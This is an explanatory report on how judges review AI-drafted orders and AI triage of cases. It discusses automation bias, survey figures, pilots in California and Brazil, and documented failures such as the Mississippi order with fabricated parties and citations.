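# Preventing rubber-stamp review when judges rely on AI drafting and triage

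## What counts as real review of a machine's work

Judges and court staff in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to research points of law, summarise files, sort incoming cases and draft orders and judgments. Courts that allow this usually require a judge to review the software's output and stay responsible for the decision. The protection this gives depends on what the judge does during the review. Court records seldom show that, since the judge signs the decision whether they read the output carefully or only glanced at it.

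Suppose a landlord in an ordinary unpaid-rent case asks for judgment without a trial. The judge opens the case and finds a finished four-page order granting the request, with citations and a space for a signature. The case file is 200 pages long and contains the lease, two years of bank statements, letters, and a handwritten answer from the tenant. The next hearing starts in six minutes, which is enough time to read the order with some care. Reading the file at two minutes a page would take more than six hours.

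The order came from a drafting system, which is software that writes all or part of a ruling, order or research memo for a judge to adopt, change or reject. A triage system may have put the case in a six-minute gap. This software sorts, ranks or flags cases, and so determines which ones get attention, from whom and how soon.

Review is substantive when the judge examines the record and the reasons well enough to notice a serious error, and is free to reject the output. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without a review that could have caught a serious error. Both definitions depend on how the judge worked, regardless of the draft's quality, so a judge who signs an order unread has rubber-stamped it even if the order is correct.

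A court can easily count approvals and overrides, but neither count says much about how well the outputs were reviewed. The approval rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer accepts, and anyone quoting it should state whether it includes outputs accepted with edits. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. If a drafting system is right 97 times in 100, a flawless reviewer will approve 97% of its drafts, only three percentage points fewer than a reviewer who signs everything. The usual explanation for approving the three wrong drafts is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement, which can affect conscientious people as well as careless ones.

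### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

People who defend a court's use of AI often say there is a "human in the loop". This can mean that the judge has the power to reject the output, that the judge has the time and information to assess it, or that the judge actually examines the case. In the rent claim, the judge has complete power to refuse the order but lacks the time to test it, and may or may not look at the tenant's answer before signing.

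Power is the easiest of these for a court to supply, since a sentence in a policy is enough, and it is the one on which judges most readily agree. *Judicial use of generative AI*, a project of the National Center for State Courts in the United States, draws on interviews in October and November 2025 with 13 state and federal judges, all early adopters of the technology. All of them held that judges must remain "the deciders". They were also well aware of the risks and adjusted their use to limit them. But the principle that judges must decide requires little review on its own, because a judge can decide a case while knowing nothing about it beyond the draft.

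The time and information a judge has for review depend on caseloads, staffing and how drafts reach the judge. Forty drafts in a four-hour session leave six minutes for each, whatever the policy says. Some judges don't even know where a text came from. When Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed US federal judges about their chambers (the judge's office and staff) for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, one replied, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." A judge in that position cannot tell which memos need checking for the mistakes typical of software.

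Examination depends on the judge's conduct, so a judge who has the power, time and information to review a draft can still fail to examine it. Two US judges, one of them in Mississippi, acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI tools to help draft court orders that contained errors, as PYMNTS noted. Both judges had been free to reject the drafts. In Spain, an instruction from the General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), which governs the country's judges, bars AI-generated content from rulings without "critical, complete, and personal validation" by the judge, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. The judge in those proceedings had used the chatbot to draft a ruling and forgotten to delete his own questions from the text, a mistake that one full reading would have caught.

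Some judges avoid the problem by writing the judgment before they consult the machine. Rozenberg's *Judging AI* reports that Sir Colin Birss, chancellor of the High Court in England and Wales, finishes a judgment and then asks a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot to find internal inconsistencies. He does not always agree with its suggestions. Because he has already read the case and formed a view, a poor output wastes a little time but is unlikely to change who wins. A judge who starts from the machine's draft has no such view to compare it with.

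### Errors of commission and errors of omission

A reviewing judge can make an error of commission, by accepting something wrong that the system put in, or an error of omission, by failing to notice something the system left out.

Respondents to the federal survey gave examples of AI output that would lead to an error of commission if a judge relied on it. One had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. Another respondent's law clerk (a lawyer on the judge's staff) wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, put the same question to an AI tool. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited did not exist.

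A reviewer can quickly find fake cases by searching a legal database. Jaitley and colleagues point out that tools from legal publishers can reduce invented citations by drawing on real case collections, but that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to remove. To find those errors, a reviewer has to read the case.

The rent claim can also illustrate an error of omission. Suppose the tenant stated in the answer, on page 143 of the file, that the landlord had agreed in writing to a lower rent for six months while the heating was broken, but the draft order does not mention this. Every citation in the order is real and every figure matches the lease, so a judge could check all four pages line by line and find nothing to correct. Omissions in triage are even harder to see. If the software fails to flag an application for urgent protection, the judge has no faulty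 document to catch because the case never reaches them.

A judge can catch a false statement by tracing each claim in the draft back to its source. Catching a missing argument requires starting from the file and asking what ought to be in the draft, which takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save. The chambers rules that judges described in the survey mostly concern false statements, such as verifying the authorities and checking that the cases exist. A few respondents recognized that such checks can miss omissions. One wrote that there is "absolutely no replacement for reading the materials submitted by the litigants". Another worried about editing even other humans' work because "I'll gloss over some nuance that I would have caught" by doing the job alone.

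### Why the judge's own judgement matters

It is fair to ask what a judge's examination adds if the software is more accurate than the judge, and there is some evidence that it can be. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a large language model, an AI that generates text, under nearly the same experimental conditions that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier used with human judges. The model applied precedent correctly and followed the law more accurately than the judges had. The paper leaves open whether that made it a better or worse judge, since its formalism closely matched that of a group of students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. The model was also given a prepared set of materials. In a live case, someone must first establish what the materials are, and a party may have left some out.

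Courts owe the people before them independence as well as accuracy. Judicial independence means that the person deciding is free of outside direction, including direction from the government that runs the court's computers. Whoever chooses a drafting system's training material and standing instructions gains some influence over every order that a judge signs unread. In a questionnaire on AI in the judiciary, the Council of Europe asked who is responsible for designing and operating the tools that judges use, and how that allocation fits with independence. According to the BOE (2026), Spain's official gazette, the country's judicial council, the CGPJ, asked in October 2024 to become the market surveillance authority, a supervisory role under the EU's AI Act, for systems that may affect the administration of justice. The government's draft law on AI took up the request.

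Judges must give reasons so that the losing party can understand the result and an appeal court can test it. A drafting system can generate plausible reasons for almost any outcome. Those reasons become the judge's own when the judge has checked them against the record and agrees with them. Otherwise, the appeal court is examining reasoning that no judge went through.

Errors of omission do the most harm to the parties' right to be heard. That right requires the judge to consider what each side has put forward. A tenant whose defence stayed on page 143 and never reached the judge has not been heard in any useful sense, even if the landlord would have won anyway. National law gives these three principles different legal force, but each depends on a judge who has engaged with the case, and having the power to reject the machine's work does not ensure that the judge has done so.

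### How many judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 active federal judges, using the same sampling rate for each type of judge. They sent the questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

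Judges mostly use AI for tasks other than drafting orders. Thirty percent of the judges surveyed used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8%, two judges, used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and another 1.8% said they used it to "make decisions". Staff used it somewhat more. Of the judges surveyed, 39.8% said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and the true figure may be higher because judges do not always know. Drafting with AI may also be growing. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) found that federal judges were exploring the tools for jury instructions and procedural histories.

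AI policies vary between chambers. A third of judges permit their staff to use AI, and some of these encourage it, while 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories are inexact, because some judges who permit AI forbid it for drafting, and some who prohibit it allow research on Westlaw, a legal database. When asked about training, 45.5% said that court administrators had provided none and 15.7% were not sure. Nearly three-quarters of those who recalled being offered training took it, or about 29% of all who answered.

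| Type of judge | Replies (response rate) | Use AI weekly or daily | Permit AI in chambers | Formally prohibit it | No official policy | Attended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 (33.7%) | 32.2% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Magistrate | 32 (18.1%) | 21.9% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| District | 43 (23.6%) | 13.9% | 33.4% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| All, including six appeal judges | 112 (22.3%) | 22.4% | 33.3% | 20.4% | 24.1% | 28.7% |

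The differences between types of judge are based on small numbers. Ten bankruptcy judges and six district judges account for the gap in weekly or daily use, and the margin of error for each type is between 14 and 17 percentage points.

The margin of error for the whole group is 9 points either way, but that covers only random sampling error, not bias from who chose to answer, and 390 of the 502 judges did not. If none of the 390 had ever used an AI tool, the share of users in the full sample would be about 14%; if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the direction of the bias is unknown, since enthusiasts may have been keener to reply and some users may have preferred not to disclose their use. Wording also matters. When a later question asked what judges used AI for, 51% answered that they did not use it in their work, although 15 of those judges had already reported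 using a listed tool. The questionnaire also had no question about how judges check what the tools produce, so the survey measures exposure to AI but provides almost no information about the quality of review.

Figures from elsewhere are rougher. A UNESCO survey across 96 countries, cited by the United Nations Development Programme, found that 44% of "judicial operators", including prosecutors and lawyers, used AI tools at work and 9% had received institutional training or guidance. Judges in England and Wales have access to Copilot on their official platform, but Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that deployment across the justice system is outpacing independent evidence about its effects.

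Brazil offers the closest comparison. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ) sent a questionnaire to every serving judge in May 2024, and 1,681 (9.1%) replied. CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* reports that 49.4% of respondents had used text-generating AI, including privately, and about a sixth had used it in their professional work. Of the judges who had used it, 76% relied mainly on free versions, and only five judges relied mainly on a tool from their own court. These figures are already old. CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in the Brazilian courts, 67 of which began in 2025, after the survey closed.

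## How drafting systems reach the judge, and where review has failed

By the time a judge opens an AI-written draft, software has chosen which parts of the case file to use, and a staff member has often edited the result. After the judge finishes, someone has to publish the order. Mistakes can enter at each of these steps, and most of the checks catch only one kind of mistake.

### From the case file to the signed order

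In the unpaid-rent claim, the lease and the landlord's request arrive as clean electronic documents, while the tenant's answer is a scan of handwriting. The drafting system must convert the scan to text before using it, and may garble the words or lose a page. Clerks who accept filings check that the party has signed the form and paid the fee. They don't normally check whether page 143 reached the drafting system intact, and nobody else does unless the court assigns someone to do it.

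The system then has to find the relevant material. A current language model can read a 200-page file at once, but large commercial and criminal files run to many thousands of pages, so drafting systems commonly search the file first and give the model only the passages that seem relevant. A typical search converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A question about missed rent payments will bring up the bank statements and the payment clause in the lease. The tenant's paragraph about the broken heating may rank too low to be selected, even though it describes the landlord's promise to accept less rent. In that case, the draft contains an error of omission before anyone has worked on it.

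Next, the model writes the draft from the selected passages, the court's instructions and the patterns it absorbed in training. Invented cases come from those patterns, because a realistic case name is a likely continuation of a legal argument whether or not the case exists. Some vendors add automatic checks. Learned Hand, a US company that makes drafting software for courts, advertises "multiple verification passes" and links from every output to the source material in the case file. These checks can catch a figure that doesn't match the lease, but not a missing defence if they compare the draft only with the passages that the search selected. A law clerk who asks a public chatbot gets no check against the case file, and the text may look just as finished.

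A law clerk or research attorney usually edits the draft, and courts concentrate their formal checks at this stage. The main one is the cite check, in which the clerk confirms, often with citation-lookup software, that each cited case exists and supports the point. A cite check does not verify that the people named in the order are parties to the case. It is also much less useful if only the clerk who produced the draft checks it, or if each of several reviewers assumes that another has done the work.

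The judge then reads the draft and checks whether the reasons support the result and whether both sides' main arguments appear. With six minutes per case, the judge has to trust that the clerk compared the draft with the file.

Finally, someone enters the order on the docket, the court's official list of filings and rulings, and the parties have to obey it. That person can check that the case number is right and the document is signed, but may have no way to tell the reviewed version from an earlier draft with a similar file name.

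### Learned Hand in two California courts

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand's software in February 2026. The fullest account is LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, which republished reporting by CalMatters. The software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges and their research attorneys mainly use it to research the law, summarise motions (requests for a ruling) and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge gives the parties before a hearing, so that they can find errors and argue against it before it becomes final. They would not have that chance with an ordinary order.

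According to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026), all of the tool's outputs link to the source material in the case file. A research attorney can therefore click on a statement about a lease, for example, and see the page it came from, but no link will lead them to a document that the draft omits.

The court has given conflicting accounts of whether judges use the software on live cases. In March 2026, KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) relayed a Los Angeles Times report that judges were already using it to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, described its use to CalMatters in much the same way. But a court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing took place on motions judges had already decided, separately from live cases, and that the court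 was "several months, if not years, away" from implementing such a tool. The contract permits testing on live cases. The court refused to answer when asked whether the plaintiffs knew that the software was being tried on their cases.

These accounts describe two different tests. In the first, judges rerun old motions and compare each AI draft with the ruling they gave. This is a sensible way to find out how often the software makes mistakes, but it reveals little about the quality of review, because a judge who has already decided a motion knows what the draft should contain. The second test, using the software on live cases, would put review under realistic pressure, but there would be no earlier ruling to compare with the draft. The court would need another way to find the errors its judges missed, and it has not described one.

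Slayton said that the court would evaluate the software every quarter but did not specify how. A spokesperson later said that the court expects the same of the software as of law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published results. These standards apply to the drafts and do not cover how judges review them.

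The contract, worth about $314,000, also includes a plan for testing the software in criminal, family and probate cases. The plan covers two important criminal motions, to exclude evidence from a trial and to seek relief after a conviction. At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch said that the software could one day assist with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which allows people to challenge convictions or sentences on the grounds of racial bias. A judge who attended worried that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Slayton and Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, denied that the court had any such plan, though the spokesperson confirmed that the contract would permit it. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, had only recently learned that the software might move beyond civil cases,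 because judges do not take part in contract negotiations.

Riverside County's superior court is running a smaller pilot under a $10,000 agreement. Seven attorneys in its civil and probate divisions have access to the software and mainly use it to draft research memos for judges. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said that the attorneys do not use it for tentative rulings and that the court has set no criteria for expanding the pilot. An attorney who knows how the software produced a memo can check it before passing it on. The judge depends on that check and may not know which parts of the memo the attorney wrote.

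Emails between Riverside and the company suggest where courts would most like help. Klapper asked for a list of the motions "that generate the most pain". For criminal cases, the court named those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. Software could save the most reading time in these cases, but its omissions would also be hardest to find.

### STJ Logos in Brazil

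Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the country's highest court for most questions of federal law, uses a drafting system on a far larger scale. Its own staff built the system, STJ Logos, which launched in February 2025. It analyses case documents, answers questions about a case in a chat window, searches past decisions and helps draft new ones. Each judge's chambers can write standing instructions for the system and share them with other chambers. The STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), which covers the court president's two-year term, gives a total of 261,117 decisions that staff drafted with the help of the system's main features between February 2025 and June 2026. That is a little under a quarter of all the court's decisions in that period, if it kept up its 2025 pace throughout.

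The STJ's 33 judges issued 781,783 decisions in 2025. Assuming 250 working days, each judge averaged about 95 decisions a day, or one every five minutes of an eight-hour day. No judge can write that many, so staff must have been drafting most of them before the court adopted Logos. The judges were already reviewing other people's text at great speed, so the system changes how staff produce a first draft more than it changes the judge's role.

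The court also reports that chambers using Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. Some of this increase may be due to extra people, since during the president's term the court called in 350 temporary judges to help the chambers and hired 214 permanent staff, most of whom went to work in the chambers. The court's chapter on AI gives no comparable figure for chambers that used Logos less, which would have helped to separate the effect of the software from that of the extra people. The increase can also reduce the time for review, because a judge who spends the same number of hours on 25% more decisions has a fifth less time for each one.

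The chapter contains no figures on how often judges or staff edited drafts, rejected them or found errors in them. The court may well be able to produce some, since it runs Logos on its own systems and describes the environment as monitored. If it keeps the drafts, it could compare each one with the decision the judge signed. This would show how much of the text changed, but it would not prove that anyone had read the case file.

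The Superior Tribunal de Justiça had been using Logos for ten months when the minutes of a December 2025 committee meeting, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2025), recorded that work had begun on internal rules for AI tools. A national rule, Resolution 615, already covered AI in the Brazilian courts. One judge at the meeting stressed the importance of telling the public about the technology and making clear that judges remain responsible for decisions.

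### The Mississippi restraining order

Neither California nor the STJ has published an account of a serious error getting past its reviewers. The best-documented failure occurred in a chambers with no dedicated drafting system, where a law clerk used a public AI tool.

In 2025, Mississippi passed a law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in its public schools and universities. Teachers, students and others sued, and on July 20, 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that stopped the state from enforcing the law. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that an appeal court later found in the order. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that were never parties to the case, and it listed two officials as defendants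 in roles in which nobody had sued them. It attributed to the law four phrases that the law does not contain, including "critical race theory". It stated without evidence that three universities or colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It also cited declarations (written witness statements) from four people who do not appear in the record and, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist".

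The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. On July 23 the court replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version backdated to July 20. The state then asked the judge to restore the original to the public record alongside the new one. He refused on August 1, calling the errors clerical and writing that "no further explanation is warranted", as the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reported.

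Wingate (2025) explained what had happened in an October letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, after Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about the use of AI. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally went through several levels of review, including a cite check, but someone had put this early draft on the docket before any review took place. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and introduced new checks in his chambers.

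On this account, the failure was at docketing, where nothing stopped an unreviewed draft from becoming a court order. That plausibly explains the first order but not the second, which the court issued after the state had warned it about fabrications. The corrected order still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of a federal appeal court. By the end of July 2025, journalists had questioned the case, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, had reported their doubts, noting that it was not certain AI had caused the errors. Either nobody checked the corrected order's citations, or somebody did and missed a case that a database search should have exposed. Wingate's letter, written about three months later, does not mention *Cousins*.

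The usual review might also have missed some of the errors in the first order. Wingate said that review included cite-checking tools, which look for problems with legal authorities. The false plaintiffs and untraceable witnesses were errors about the case itself, so a reviewer would have had to compare the order with the complaint and the list of filings to find them. The clerk had asked Perplexity to bring together that same public material.

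Wingate explained that by "clerical" he had meant failures to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the judgment on the merits. That distinction is hard to maintain here, because a party seeking an emergency order has to show that it will otherwise suffer serious harm. A statement that three institutions have already cancelled programmes is evidence of harm, so if it is false, the case for the order is weaker.

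Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which kept the law blocked while the case continued, and the state appealed. On October 22, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set the injunction aside and ordered the case transferred to another judge. The court describes reassignment as an extraordinary power and rarely uses it (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job" and criticised "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". A second judge joined the opinion, while the third, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with its final paragraph, which set the injunction aside and ordered the reassignment. The panel did not decide whether the law was constitutional and imposed no sanction on Wingate. Mississippi could enforce the law again in the meantime,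 so the plaintiffs lost their protection partly because of errors made in the judge's chambers.

### Unauthorised research in New Jersey and a lawyer's draft in Georgia

Three weeks before the Mississippi order, US District Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) listed the errors that the defendants' lawyers had reported. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they were not alleged to have made, and attributed other quotations to court decisions that did not contain them. It also said that judges in earlier cases had refused to dismiss claims that they had in fact dismissed. Confirming that the cases existed would not have exposed these misreported outcomes.

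Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, but staff and interns had learned of the ban only by word of mouth. He has since put it in writing. A ban may reduce AI use, but it also gives anyone who breaks it a reason to keep quiet. Colleagues who believe no AI text is reaching them are then less likely to look for the errors it tends to contain.

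Neals also wrote that the opinion was an early draft that had reached the docket before review. He withdrew it the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one on August 19, 2025. Grassley mistakenly complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. In a footnote, the court acknowledged that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but did not mention AI.

The two judges' letters are the main evidence that their normal review processes would have worked if staff had followed them. But the letters are dated one day apart and share whole sentences, including "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." They probably draw on a common text, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent accounts. Neither judge states who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it himself, although Grassley had asked Neals to describe his and his staff's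 review. The corrected order in Mississippi also suggests that a second look in the same chambers did not reliably catch even an invented case.

A draft can also come from outside the court. In 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case, that relied on nonexistent cases. One side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the judge had signed it. US trial judges often ask a party's lawyer to prepare an order, so a ban on AI inside chambers would not have kept this text out. The judge's review was the last check before the order took effect, and the judge did not catch the false citations.

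### Why the known failures are the obvious ones

In Mississippi and New Jersey, lawyers for a party could find the errors because the state of Mississippi knew who had sued it, and CorMedix's lawyers could search the company's statements for the words the judge had quoted. Both parties also had the money and motive to check the rulings closely. A tenant without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice an invented precedent in an order for unpaid rent, or to know how to challenge it.

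Counts of known incidents are a poor guide to how often judges' orders contain AI errors. The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of cases in which lawyers, judges or people representing themselves made mistakes with AI, as LAist reported. Judges account for only a small part of them, which may partly be because they face less scrutiny. Opponents want to discredit a lawyer's filing, and the judge can punish the lawyer for errors in it. But parties may be reluctant to accuse a judge of carelessness, and an appeal court reviews the judge's order only if someone pays for an appeal.

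Errors of reasoning are even harder to trace to software. If an AI draft gives too little weight to a witness or applies the wrong legal test, the result looks like an ordinary judicial mistake. The losing side may appeal, but it has no reason to suspect that AI caused the error. In the Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit concluded that Wingate's orders had also misread Supreme Court precedents, but the panel could not tell where the misreadings came from. Smith blamed the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for ignoring and manipulating the law. At the hearing, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, a judge had asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. The text of an order cannot settle that question, because it gives the judge's stated reasons but not what the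 judge read before adopting them.

Courts can also make their failures harder to study by removing faulty rulings from public view, as Wingate and Neals both did. They explained that they did not want anyone to rely on the rulings in later cases. The Fifth Circuit could examine Wingate's original order because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion, and Smith wrote that the panel was "lucky" they had.

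## How triage systems decide which cases a judge examines

Lawyers in Mississippi and New Jersey could check the faulty orders, but the only evidence of a triage mistake may be a case in the wrong queue.

Triage software first classifies a case with a label, such as "undefended rent claim", or gives it a score. The score, often between 0 and 1, measures how closely the case resembles earlier ones that needed a judge's time. The software flags cases that score above a threshold set by the court. A routing rule then sends each case to full review, to a standard draft that the judge only has to sign, to a staff queue or to a later date. A Los Angeles tool for default judgments, which courts grant when the defendant has not responded, also flags cases.

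Suppose the court in the unpaid-rent claim flags every case that scores 0.5 or more. If the tenant's handwritten answer scans badly, the software may find no defence in it and score the case at 0.3. The claim then goes to the standard-draft queue and reaches the judge in the six-minute gap. With a clean scan, it might have scored 0.6 and got a proper hearing. The court has routed the claim using a threshold someone chose, perhaps months earlier, without anyone deciding that this tenant's defence was weak.

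### Victor and Athos in Brazil

The Supremo Tribunal Federal, Brazil's constitutional court, hears most appeals from lower courts only if they raise a constitutional question that matters beyond the parties. It assigns each of these questions to a numbered "theme", and lower courts must follow its ruling on that theme. The court and the University of Brasília built a system called Victor to match new appeals to themes. *Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023) contains the court's own description of how Victor works.

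In about five seconds, Victor converts scanned pages to text, finds where each document begins and ends, picks out five important types of document and suggests one or more themes. The developers trained it on 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017, using only the 27 most frequent themes. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018), an early study from the project, describes the stamps, stains, handwritten notes and multi-document PDFs that made the files difficult to work with.

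Staff check each match the system suggests. If an appeal matches a theme that the court has already decided, the court can return it to the lower court as inadmissible (Barroso and Mello, 2025, *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*). Appeals without a match go to an individual justice. A matched appeal therefore usually gets less attention, so a false match is the mistake most likely to harm a party, while a missed match mainly takes some of a justice's time.

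The court's technology department gave the latest figure for Victor's accuracy in June 2025, in written answers reported in *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Coelho, 2025). Accuracy varies by theme and is about 90% for the themes that arrive most often. The department did not define accuracy. If it means that nine in ten suggested themes are correct, staff have to catch about 100 false matches in every 1,000 suggestions. The court does not regularly report on Victor's performance because, it says, the software only makes suggestions.

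Victor also stops suggesting themes that rarely come up. This is technically reasonable, because software learns little from a handful of examples. Rare themes are common in this kind of work. *GLARE* (2024), which tested software on a similar task, used 7,967 appeals spread unevenly over 190 themes, an average of 42 each. But when Victor suggests nothing, the analyst needs to know whether it checked for the right theme and found no match or no longer checks for that theme. Coelho points out that the public does not know which themes are switched off, so parties cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

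The Superior Tribunal de Justiça has used Athos since 2019 to group similar cases so that staff can find repeated legal questions. Its developers trained it on 328,000 documents. Like a drafting system's search, it compares documents by meaning, representing each as 300 numbers. This works well when the grouped cases all raise the same legal question, but it is riskier when one case differs from the rest in a single important fact, as the rent claim on page 143 does.

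The Superior Tribunal de Justiça told Salomão and colleagues that six people using Athos now identify repetitive cases better than 32 people did before. The court gave no measurements to support the claim about quality. Its AI office said the tool's impact was hard to measure because the office had no remit to audit other departments. In December 2025, according to the court's minutes, the same office described the limitations of the current grouping tool to a committee and presented plans for a more precise one. The minutes do not name the tool.

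The Supremo Tribunal Federal reported that it could not yet measure a significant productivity gain from its Victor software, because staff review Victor's suggestions in the same way they analyse appeals without it. If that is accurate, the review is probably substantive, but it uses up the time the software was meant to save.

All these performance figures come from the courts that built the systems. Siqueira, Cardin and Saldanha (2026), in *Inteligência artificial nos tribunais brasileiros*, reviewed 58 studies and 23 official documents and found reports of processing times falling by as much as 95% in specific cases. They caution that much of the data is self-reported and that they had no control group, so other reforms may explain part of the gains.

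### PretorIA in Colombia and Prometea in Argentina

In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through a fast procedure called a tutela. Every tutela ruling goes to the Constitutional Court, which chooses a few to review. Derechos Digitales' *AI and Inclusion* reports that the court received 620,242 files in 2019 and issued 404 judgments from this process, about one for every 1,500 files. Intake has since grown to 5,000 a day, according to an El Tiempo headline cited in Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026).

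Two justices, drawn by lot each month, select the cases. They consider only cases that one of them or a staff unit has preselected, or that someone has asked them to look at. Law students write many of the summaries used in preselection. The court designed PretorIA to help with this process but had not yet deployed it when the Derechos Digitales researchers studied it in 2020, so their account covers only the plans. An earlier trial, from November 2018 to January 2019, used Argentina's Prometea. Among other lessons, the court identified problems with the quality of the information and a risk that some variables would bias the software.

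Even before PretorIA, the justices could not have read most of these files. Good software might find important cases that an overworked student would miss. But different students are likely to overlook different cases, while a single system can miss the same kind every time, such as cases with poor scans or an unfamiliar legal argument.

The public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires has used Prometea since 2017 to help prepare the legal opinions it gives to the city's highest court. The software compares a new case with earlier ones and proposes the solution used in them. It can also draft the opinion, and a prosecutor who agrees with the draft only has to sign it. The software's classification of the case therefore determines which draft the prosecutor sees, and a misclassified case can lead to a well-written opinion on the wrong question. The court still decides the case, but it starts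 from the prosecutor's opinion.

The best-known claims for Prometea concern speed. The University of Buenos Aires laboratory that promotes it says the system generated more than 100 notifications in under two minutes at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, where the job used to take two or three working days. When the Derechos Digitales researchers looked for Prometea on the website of the Organization of American States, they found only a presentation by the laboratory's director. Even if the claim is correct, generating notifications quickly does not show that the software sorts cases accurately.

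### Why judges cannot see triage errors

Judges cannot correct the routing of a case they don't know about, although they can reject a bad draft. When a system flags cases for full review, the only triage errors judges routinely see are flagged cases that turn out to be simple. They may reasonably ask for a higher flagging threshold to save time, without seeing that it would also leave more of the important cases unflagged. Pretrial risk scores pose a different problem, since the judge normally has both the score and the defendant's case to consider.

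Courts may regard triage as the safer use of AI. Luís Roberto Barroso, a former president of the Supremo Tribunal Federal, declined to release a tool for drafting decisions because he thought the practice was not yet mature enough, but the court kept using Victor, which suggests themes for appeals. Barroso and Mello write that all the court's AI tools operate under human supervision. For Victor, this means that staff check the suggested themes. They can correct a false match if they read the appeal without assuming that the suggestion is right.

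A triage label can make a misclassified appeal harder to notice. An analyst who opens a file marked with a theme may look for reasons the theme fits instead of asking what the appeal is about. A judge who sees "repetitive" or "inadmissible" on a file may expect nothing new and skim the one paragraph that raises a new point. This is a plausible form of automation bias, but the courts' descriptions of Victor and Athos do not mention any test for it.

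### How many cases a random check can miss

Suppose a court receives 10,000 cases, of which 500 need a judge's full attention. The triage system flags 1,500 cases, including 450 of the 500.

| | Needs full attention | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,450 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The system flagged 90% of the important cases and sorted 89% of all cases correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of success here, because a system that flagged nothing would sort 95% of cases correctly while missing every important one. The 50 missed cases make up about 0.6% of the unflagged cases, so a judge who checked a few unflagged files would probably find none of them.

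A larger random check can also miss every important case. If a share *p* of the pile needs full attention, the chance that none of 300 randomly chosen files does is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With 50 important cases among 8,500, a court would have about a 17% chance of finding none of them, and might then conclude that the system was missing nothing. It would need to check about 500 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

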